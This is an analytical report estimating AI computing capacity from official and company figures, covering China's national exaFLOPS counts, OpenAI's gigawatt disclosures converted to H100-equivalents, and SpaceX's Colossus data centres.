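The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) compiles the national figure from entries by data centre operators. In Shanghai, for example, the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization acted on the ministry's instructions and told operators to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each on a national platform, and to update their figures by 13 January (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). That threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for roughly 170 H100s with their servers. The published totals have no breakdown by chip, so an outsider can't tell how much of the capacity is old, foreign or Chinese-made.

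The figures use FP16 precision, at least in recent reports. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, states this for the end of 2025, and Xinhua (2026) does so for the end of June 2026. Neither specifies whether the figures are for dense or sparse computation.

Earlier figures used a different unit. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), citing the ministry, puts intelligent computing at 90 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 exaFLOPS of computing of all kinds. The Digital China Summit (2025) website gives the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 as 748 exaFLOPS. China's AI capacity did not grow eightfold in three months; the older counts converted everything to FP32. Lanyun's summary of a 2022 white paper from a state think tank labels AI computing as FP32, and *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the old national target for 2025 as 300 exaFLOPS of FP32. An A100 is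 16 times as fast at dense FP16 as at ordinary FP32, and a V100 is eight times as fast, so the change of unit can account for the whole jump.

People still mix up the two series. The Digital China Summit page describes the 748 exaFLOPS as 35 percent of China's total computing power, which would put the total at about 2,140 exaFLOPS, compared with 280 a quarter earlier. The 35 percent almost certainly comes from the FP32 series. Comparing the 90 exaFLOPS for 2024 with the 1,590 for 2025 also mixes the series and gives a false 18-fold increase.

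The national total also depends on the method of counting. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, gives two figures for 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025). It gets 230 exaFLOPS when it counts data centres and 435 when it adds up the servers shipped over six years. The second figure includes machines in small server rooms and company offices, and perhaps some no longer in use.

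### Whether the published points agree

| End of | ExaFLOPS | Rise over the quarter | H100e at dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 5% | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 34% | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% | 2.62 million |

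The reported growth rates are consistent with the totals. The increase from 788 exaFLOPS, in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, to 2,185 a year later matches the 177 percent growth that Xinhua reported. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the ministry, gave the figure for September 2026. His growth rate of 146 percent, which 24 Chasa (2026) also reports, implies 1,054 exaFLOPS in September 2025, which is plausible because it falls between the figures before and after it.

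The rise from 1,054 to 1,590 exaFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025 looks odd, however, because it is equivalent to adding 540,000 H100s in three months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, had sold 907,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in total by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. It is hard to see where enough chips for such a quarter would have come from. More likely, the yearly registration drive added machines from earlier months to the December total all at once. If so, the annual growth rates for June and September 2026 are calculated correctly but partly reflect the late registration of existing machines.

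Official bodies also disagree with each other. The ministry and the National Data Administration gave the same figure for the end of 2025, 1,590 exaFLOPS, which the ministry first announced in January (China Daily, 2026; Global Times, 2026). For the end of June 2026, however, the director of the National Institute of Data Development put capacity at 2,400 exaFLOPS (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10 percent above the ministry's 2,185. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports the state planning commission's figure for the end of July as more than 2,450 exaFLOPS, which fits the institute's series better than the ministry's. It implies growth in July of more than 2 percent from the institute's June figure, but more than 12 percent from the ministry's.

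The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur give a similar figure. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that they forecast 2,576.5 exaFLOPS for 2026, which implies 1,371 for 2025. The ministry's total for 2025 is 16 percent higher. In early 2025, Gu reported that IDC and Inspur expected only 1,037 for that year.

### The "dark compute" comparison

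In April 2026, when the count stood at 1,882 exaFLOPS, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared it with China's entries on the TOP500 list and raised the possibility of a hidden "dark pool" of computing. Like Google's comparison with El Capitan, this one mixes different measures, in this case peak FP16 performance and FP64 Linpack scores. By the article's own account, the two are not directly comparable, and 1,882 exaFLOPS would be 120 to 230 by the list's standard.

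The remaining gap of several hundredfold can be explained without secret machines, because Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best systems and AI data centres in any country rarely run Linpack. The ratio is also very unstable. China's total on the list was then about 0.3 exaFLOPS, and in June the LineShine machine alone added 2.2, which would have cut the ratio from 6,000 to below 1,000.

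### Outside estimates of China's capacity

Counting chips is a better test. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figure for legal purchases, about 460,000 H100e, is the most certain because the sellers are public companies. For smuggling, the article uses an outside estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 and its own simulation for 2025, which gives a median of 312,000 H100e.

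The official count should leave out chips rented abroad, so the two totals cover different things. But the legal imports, the smuggled chips and Huawei's 910Cs together come to 1.6 million H100e, before adding 600,000 of Huawei's older 910Bs and the output of other Chinese makers. The ministry's figure for the end of March 2026 converts to 1.9 million H100e, which is about what that supply suggests, so the official total is unlikely to be greatly exaggerated. The match also supports reading the ministry's figure as dense FP16, since a sparse figure would mean only about half as many chips.

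In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimates the total from demand and also gets 2.8 million. It estimates that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Dividing by a utilisation of 55 percent gives 431,000, and training adds 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 percent of the national fleet is at work at any moment, which multiplies the sum by five. It considers 10 to 30 percent possible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The author hadn't seen the other total beforehand, but the result depends so heavily on this last assumption that the match is only weak confirmation.

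In the most recent estimate, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e in autumn 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of that is remote access to foreign clouds, which leaves 3.6 million in China, compared with 2.6 million in the official count. Unregistered smuggled chips, chips awaiting installation, or errors in either figure could explain part of the difference.

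### Huawei's Horinger site

Researchers can use satellite images to check a single site's capacity without relying on the ministry or the operator. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The researchers identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat they can remove from their type, size and number, and used that to estimate the IT power inside. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips, and put the total capacity of the remaining four buildings at 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* lists two cross-checks of similar size, the site's substation (304 megawatts) and its backup generators (230 megawatts).

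Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or colour artefacts left in an image by moving fan blades. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates their IT power at 170 megawatts, after allowing for the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. The researchers inferred which chips were inside by matching each building's opening date to Huawei's sales four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

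The result is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China, and only two of the Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because its energy is practically free. This approach takes more power. The Horinger site uses about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with roughly 830 for NVIDIA's GB200. China may well be able to afford the electricity, but it also needs the extra chips. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of those NVIDIA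 ships, mainly because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that a large national total is of limited use for training a frontier model if it is spread over many competing companies.

### China and the United States

The United States publishes no national count, so every comparison mixes sources, and the results vary widely. In Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives China 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent, or 2.2 times as much. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead in computing power for AI training at about 16-fold.

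These can both be roughly right. Wu was speaking of computing capacity in general, which would include China's many ordinary servers, while the American lead is concentrated in the newest AI chips and in very large clusters. ChinaTalk's estimate falls in between. Its 2.8 million H100e, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, was 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by then. Wu's percentages are the least useful of the three for questions about frontier AI.

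### Idle data centres and the official reply

In 2022 China launched East Data, West Computing, a programme to build data centres in western provinces, where land and power are cheap, for customers in the crowded east. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the programme has fallen somewhat short of expectations, with data centres standing idle and operators struggling to sell their capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* also describes AI chips sitting idle in remote provinces. Newer sites are closer to large cities, and the plan is to use the remote ones for training, where distance from users matters less than it does when answering their queries.

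Chinese official sources acknowledge the problem. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) finds that utilisation differs greatly between AI data centres and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned investment companies. Zheng and Mou's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, an otherwise enthusiastic article about Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, lists utilisation among the things the city still has to improve.

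ChinaTalk's estimate that 10 to 30 percent of the fleet is in use rests on conversations and common opinion in the industry. Horinger's 76 percent is the share of racks that contain equipment, not the share of chips in use. SenseTime says that little of its capacity is idle, which suggests that commercial operators in big cities do better than the average. That would fit CAICT's finding, but SenseTime has an obvious interest in saying so.

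The ministry has responded by promising better planning. *2025中国算力大会* (Huanqiu, 2025) reports that vice-minister Xiong Jijun pledged in August 2025 to guide construction in an orderly way and use computing resources more efficiently. *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) reports that in April 2026 his colleague Zhang Yunming spoke of "demand-driven" development and of "computing power banks" and "computing power supermarkets", which would presumably help owners of spare capacity find customers. A national platform already monitors 1,129 facilities, but according to the National Data Administration it could schedule only 110 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 7 percent of the total. A utilisation rate published alongside the exaFLOPS figure would show more clearly than any of this how much of the capacity is used.

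### The forecast for 2030

Liu expects intelligent computing to approach 10,000 exaFLOPS by 2030, with 85 percent of it going to inference, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. This is close to the ministry's target of 9,800 (Exame, *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030*, 2026) and to the 10,524 that IDC and Inspur forecast. The three figures are probably not independent.

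At dense FP16, 10,000 exaFLOPS is about 10 million H100e. Reaching that total from September 2026 requires growth of 37 percent a year, a quarter of the latest annual rate of 146 percent. If the latest rate continued, China would reach it in spring 2028. The Institute for Progress expects about 6 million H100e inside China by the end of 2027, three-fifths of that total.

Money could limit the plan more than the growth rate suggests. The plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) of spending on information infrastructure, including networks, from 2026 to 2030. The added AI capacity alone would cost around $650 billion at Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger of $79,000 per H100e. That estimate uses the same $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI applies to American sites, and Chinese construction may be cheaper. Memory supply matters at least as much. Epoch AI expects Chinese production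 to grow quickly, cutting NVIDIA's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If production grows that quickly, the 2030 target looks cautious.

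## OpenAI: three gigawatt figures turned into chips

OpenAI states its computing capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Power figures avoid the confusion over number formats that affects exaFLOPS claims, but they don't show which chips use the power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 3.4 zettaFLOPS at dense FP8. This is slightly more than the 1.61 million H100e converted from the Chinese government's count for all of China at the same date.

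### What OpenAI published

The three figures come from a single sentence in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published on 18 January 2026. She wrote that compute had grown "9.5X from 2023 to 2025" and listed the gigawatts for each year. She wanted to show that computing capacity limits revenue. Annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion over the same years, and she argued that more capacity would have brought in customers faster.

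Friar didn't say whether the gigawatts were IT power or facility power, which chips they ran, or whether they included the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. She also didn't say whether each figure was a year-end total or an average, but an OpenAI chart in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has the axis label "ending GW", so the figures are for the end of each year. The last one is marked "2025E", meaning an estimate.

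Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's plot to get more precise figures, but the heights match the rounded labels. If each figure could be off by up to 0.05 GW, capacity grew between 7.4-fold and 13-fold from 2023 to 2025. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 2023 figure, because 0.05 GW is a quarter of that year's total but less than 3 percent of the total for 2025.

### From gigawatts to chips

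Epoch AI converts the figures with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The table shows the median and the 90 percent range for each step at the end of 2025.

| Step | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
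| Factor for IT or facility power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Factor for errors in OpenAI's own total | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Equipment outside the servers | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| **Computing capacity** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million H100e** |

Whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power affects the low end of the estimate most. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that it meant IT power and a 10 percent chance that it meant facility power, in which case the simulation divides by a PUE of between 1.1 and 1.7. At a PUE of 1.4, the estimate drops to 1.24 million H100e, almost exactly the bottom of the published range. Epoch AI favours IT power because technology companies usually quote it and because assuming facility power gives a surprisingly small fleet. Both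 reasons are reasonable, but neither is based on a statement from OpenAI. A reader who puts the chance of facility power above 10 percent has reason to favour the lower half of the range.

Epoch AI next works out which chips used the power. It assumes that OpenAI used only NVIDIA chips before 2026, because its deals for other makers' chips had not reached significant scale. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix NVIDIA sold that year, excluding chips made for China. Finally, it assumes that these chips stayed in the fleet, since cloud contracts often run for about five years.

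The mix has to be weighted by power. In Epoch AI's example, NVIDIA sells a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s at 1,000 watts each in the same year. The H100s account for 60 percent of the power, so a developer that added 100 MW that year probably added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

The table below applies the 14 percent allowance for equipment outside the servers to each chip. The last column divides each chip's speed in H100e by the resulting wattage.

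| Chip | Server watts per GPU | IT watts per GPU | H100e per GPU | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,140 |

The A100 has no FP8 mode, so the comparison uses its 8-bit integer speed. The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but slightly worse on this measure, because it draws more power for the same 8-bit speed.

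Epoch AI's simulation estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for every Blackwell chip (the GB200 and GB300) at the end of 2025. In the simulation, Blackwell made up 40 percent of these chips but about half of their electrical power and 63 percent of their computing capacity. Counting GPUs alone would therefore understate Blackwell's share of OpenAI's computing capacity.

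Deployment lag affects the estimate by changing this mix of chips. NVIDIA began selling Blackwell around the end of 2024, so if chips took two quarters to reach OpenAI instead of half a quarter, more of the 2025 additions would be Hoppers. Uncertainty about the lag could move the estimate down by 17 percent or up by 16 percent. The lag was probably long in early 2025, because GB200 racks overheated and many cloud companies that had received them reportedly installed them months late.

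The assumption that OpenAI got the average mix is hard to check. OpenAI is one of NVIDIA's most important end customers and may have received Blackwells early. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) confirms that its main site, in Abilene, Texas, runs GB200s. OpenAI would have ended 2025 with 1.96 million H100e if all the power it added that year had gone to GB200s, and with 1.28 million if it had all gone to Hoppers. Both extremes fall within Epoch AI's range, so the mix is unlikely to make the estimate badly wrong.

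### Why computing capacity grew faster than power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for all three years. The last two columns below show these estimates divided by OpenAI's disclosed power.

| End of | Power (GW) | H100e | H100e per MW, whole fleet | H100e per MW, added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 | 708 |
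| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 | 1,044 |

In 2025 OpenAI's power grew 3.2-fold and its computing capacity 4.5-fold. Capacity grew faster than power because capacity per megawatt rose by 43 percent as OpenAI added Blackwells. That gain was smaller the year before because OpenAI was mostly adding Hoppers to a fleet that already had many of them. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity about 17-fold.

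OpenAI's revenue tracked its capacity much more closely in gigawatts than in H100e. Annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, so the two curves in Friar's comparison match well. Revenue per H100e, however, fell from about $19,000 in 2023 to $11,500 in 2025. Friar's claim that a shortage of capacity held back sales may still be true, but three data points that match in one unit and diverge in another are weak evidence for it.

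### The check against spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals for a second estimate of OpenAI's fleet. If spending grew smoothly over the two years, it was running at about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then divides these rates by rental prices to get the size of the fleet.

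| End of | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

On that smooth growth path, Epoch AI's spending estimates correspond to prices of about $2.30 an hour in 2024 and $1.70 in 2025.

The two methods agree within 6 percent for 2025, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32 percent higher. The most likely reason is that OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under long contracts. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to just over $2 during 2024. At $3 an hour, $10.2 billion a year would rent about 388,000 H100e, almost exactly the power estimate. Spending might also have accelerated late in 2025, which would make the rate at the end of 2024 lower than a smooth curve suggests. The bill may include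 storage and ordinary processors too. Rounding explains little of the gap, since even 0.65 GW would raise the power estimate by only 8 percent.

Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power for specific dates, while the spending method requires guessing both the December rate and the price. That preference seems right for estimating the size of the fleet. The choice matters more for estimating growth in 2025, which is 3.2-fold by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method.

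The close match for 2025 between the estimates from power and spending is also not full confirmation, because the two aren't fully independent. Epoch AI wrote in May that it read the gigawatts as IT power partly because this agreed better with its estimate from spending.

NVIDIA's annual report offers some outside support. It attributes "a meaningful amount" of the company's revenue to cloud purchases by one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself. Companies often single out a customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of revenue, though NVIDIA gave no percentage. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13 percent of that.

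### How much goes to research

OpenAI's compute spending is split roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. In 2025 it spent about $8 billion on compute for R&D, out of total R&D expenses of $19 billion. Based on the even split, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses half of its chips, or about 900,000 H100e, for R&D.

That step assumes a dollar buys as much capacity for inference as for training. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines, so inference may get somewhat more than half of the chips for half of the money.

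The R&D share was higher in 2024. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research that year, so training and research together made up 69 percent. The total, $5.8 billion, is $1 billion less than the cloud bill, perhaps because OpenAI was spreading the cost of research computing over several years. Most of the R&D capacity went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released. Dividing a year's R&D capacity by the number of new models would therefore greatly overstate the computing used to train each one.

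### Models that Microsoft runs

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably exclude these machines. In May 2026 it estimated that they equalled about 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet, and at most 50 percent. By September it was treating 25 percent as a high estimate. Adding 25 percent would bring the total for the end of 2025 to 2.18 million H100e, about the top of the published range.

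OpenAI did not control these machines and received only 20 percent of the revenue from them. It gave up that share in April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their agreement, which weakened the case for counting the machines further. The lower figure is better for judging what OpenAI can train, but an estimate of all the computing devoted to OpenAI's models should include Microsoft's machines.

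### The investor memo

On 8 April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, gives the fullest account. In the memo, OpenAI repeated its series from 0.2 to 1.9 GW and said that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030 and had already identified more than 8 GW. A person familiar with the plans told taekim that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from, which leaves about 8 GW of the target with no known source.

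OpenAI also estimated the capacity of Anthropic, its closest rival, at 1.4 GW in 2025, 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the "low-double-digit range" in 2027, according to Ghaffary in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*.

OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small. Anthropic had just announced a powerful new model, Mythos, and reported that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was also considering a stock-market listing. Neither taekim nor Ghaffary reports how OpenAI arrived at its estimates.

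OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic is higher than Anthropic's spending suggests. It is 74 percent of OpenAI's own power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed, were cheaper to rent. The two companies' figures may also be based on different accounting. OpenAI's limited knowledge of Anthropic's contracts is probably a bigger problem with the 1.4 GW figure than bias, since a rival trying to belittle Anthropic would hardly have chosen such a high number. Epoch AI uses the figure as the starting point for its own estimate of Anthropic's fleet, but allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

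The forecasts deserve more suspicion because they support the memo's main claim, that OpenAI's lead was "widening", and investors could not check them for months. By May, some outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If those forecasters are right, OpenAI underestimated its rival by at least 1 GW and its lead will have disappeared.

Anthropic neither confirmed nor disputed the estimates. When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, on a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for about 3.5 GW from 2027. Rao had called the deal Anthropic's "most significant compute commitment to date" and part of a "disciplined approach". His statement predates the memo, though some coverage presented it as a reply.

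The word "disciplined" relates to a longer argument. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some unnamed competitors were "YOLO-ing" (from "you only live once") by taking on too much financial risk. OpenAI answered in the memo that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Anthropic's outages that spring lend some support to OpenAI's claim, but they don't show whether OpenAI can pay for what it has ordered.

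### Spending and targets during 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that he put the 2017 figure at about $30 million. The 2026 budget is three times the 2025 bill. At $1.70 to $2 per H100e-hour, it would pay for an average of 2.9 to 3.4 million H100e over the year. If the fleet grew smoothly from 1.74 million, it would end 2026 at roughly 4.4 to 5.8 million. These estimates are rough because rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, while newer chips made each H100e cheaper to provide.

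OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was below that budget's quarterly average. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion, while $50 billion a year averages $12.5 billion a quarter for computing alone.

In February, OpenAI told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported the first increase in July. A company presentation from the same month put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan cautions that part of the 43 percent increase since February may be a change of definition, because the February figure was for "compute" and the July one was for computing power and infrastructure.

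The July budget of $856 billion is consistent with the 30 GW target. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on a fleet that averaged about 1.1 GW, or roughly $14.5 billion per gigawatt per year. Growing smoothly from 1.9 GW to 30 GW over five years would use about 51 gigawatt-years, which would cost $740 billion at that price. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027 on the way to 30 GW, as "low-double-digit" might mean, the total rises to 70 gigawatt-years and about $1 trillion. The July budget falls between these two estimates. February's $600 billion would have been too little on either path unless the price per gigawatt fell.

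On the smooth path, computing would cost OpenAI around $330 billion in 2030, nearly as much as the $350 billion of revenue that the July presentation projected for that year. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, slightly less than it had projected in May despite the larger budget. Stan attributes the decrease to partners, who finance much of the construction.

Several larger gigawatt figures published during the year do not continue the series of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW. OpenAI announced in April that it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, the total includes newly signed contracts, with 3 GW added in 90 days, 2 GW of it from Amazon. Most of that capacity did not yet exist. Abilene, the most advanced of OpenAI's Stargate sites, was running at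 an estimated 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

Gigawatt figures also come from commitments to chip makers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030. It also reports a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that several chip makers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers. Adding up suppliers' announcements could therefore overstate what OpenAI will install.

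OpenAI's chips are also becoming more varied, which makes it harder to convert power into chip counts. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, lists Amazon's cloud, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers and describes Jalapeño, its first in-house inference chip. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply 457 MW of AMD chips over six years, equal to almost a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. NVIDIA's sales mix will be a poorer guide to this more varied fleet than it was to the 2025 fleet.

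The 30 GW of IT power for 2030 would be about 36 million H100e at the GB200's efficiency, or about 105 million at the density NVIDIA gives for Rubin.

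## SpaceX: quarterly nameplate gigawatts and rented chips

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also states its computing capacity in gigawatts and has given a new figure every quarter since its stock-market listing in June 2026. It entered the AI business in February 2026 by acquiring xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of the Grok models. At the end of September 2026 it had 1.7 GW of what it calls "nameplate" compute, a term it doesn't explain. It rents a large share of the chips to other AI developers, which also count them in their own totals.

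### The series and its missing definition

| End of | Nameplate compute (GW) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 |
| September 2025 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 |
| December 2026 (target) | 2.5 to 3 |

Finance chief Bret Johnsen gave the March figure and the two June figures on SpaceX's first earnings call, in August (transcript, SpaceX 2026). Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports the two September figures, which come from the third-quarter results. SpaceX has not given a figure for December 2025.

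A power station's nameplate capacity is the maximum output its manufacturer rates it for. By analogy, SpaceX's figure should be the rated power of installed equipment, whether or not it is in use. The analogy doesn't settle whether the figure covers only the computers (IT power) or the whole site.

The glossary in SpaceX's listing prospectus, the *S-1/A*, defines a gigawatt and PUE but not "nameplate". It defines "AI compute" to include power systems as well as processors, networking and storage, which suggests that nameplate figures may cover the whole site. "Gigawatt-scale" is defined even more loosely, as describing facilities designed to "generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt, so a site could qualify based on how much power it generates.

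### Colossus 1 and 2, phase by phase

Nearly all of the capacity is at two sites: Colossus 1 in Memphis, and Colossus 2, which has buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. The prospectus says the two sites together provided about 1.0 GW, the same as the company-wide figure for March. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for the last row, which is Epoch AI's total of about 1.4 million H100e for mid-2026 minus the earlier phases.

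| Phase | Chips | H100e | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | 100,000 Hoppers | 100,000 | September 2024 |
| Colossus 1, second phase | 100,000 Hoppers | 100,000 | by February 2025 |
| Colossus 1, Blackwell addition | 30,000 GB200s | 76,000 | by the end of 2025 |
| Colossus 2, first phase | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | by October 2025 |
| Colossus 2, second phase | 110,000 GB300s | 278,000 | by April 2026 |
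| Colossus 2, later additions | about 224,000 Blackwells | 568,000 | by mid-2026 |

Epoch AI takes many of its chip counts from SpaceX's own statements, so their agreement on chip numbers is not an independent check. Satellite images mainly help with timing. They indicate that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026, while SpaceX's figure of 1.0 GW for 31 March requires the second phase to be nearly complete by then. Together, the two sources place the second phase in the first quarter of 2026.

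The first phase of Colossus 2 also roughly matches SpaceX's nameplate figure, which rose by 0.2 GW between June and September 2025. The phase's 110,000 GB200s need about 0.23 GW of IT power, so most of the chips were probably in place by the end of September, just before the date Epoch AI gives.

Capacity at the end of 2025 is harder to estimate, because SpaceX gave no figure and a phase can come online in parts. Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that some of the second phase was already running on 31 December. It estimates that the lab was using 635,000 H100e in total on that date, including capacity rented elsewhere, with a 90 percent range of 587,000 to 787,000. For the end of 2024 it estimates 203,000 H100e. The main uncertainty in that estimate is how much of Colossus 1's second phase had started, which Epoch AI assumes was between 40 and 95 percent.

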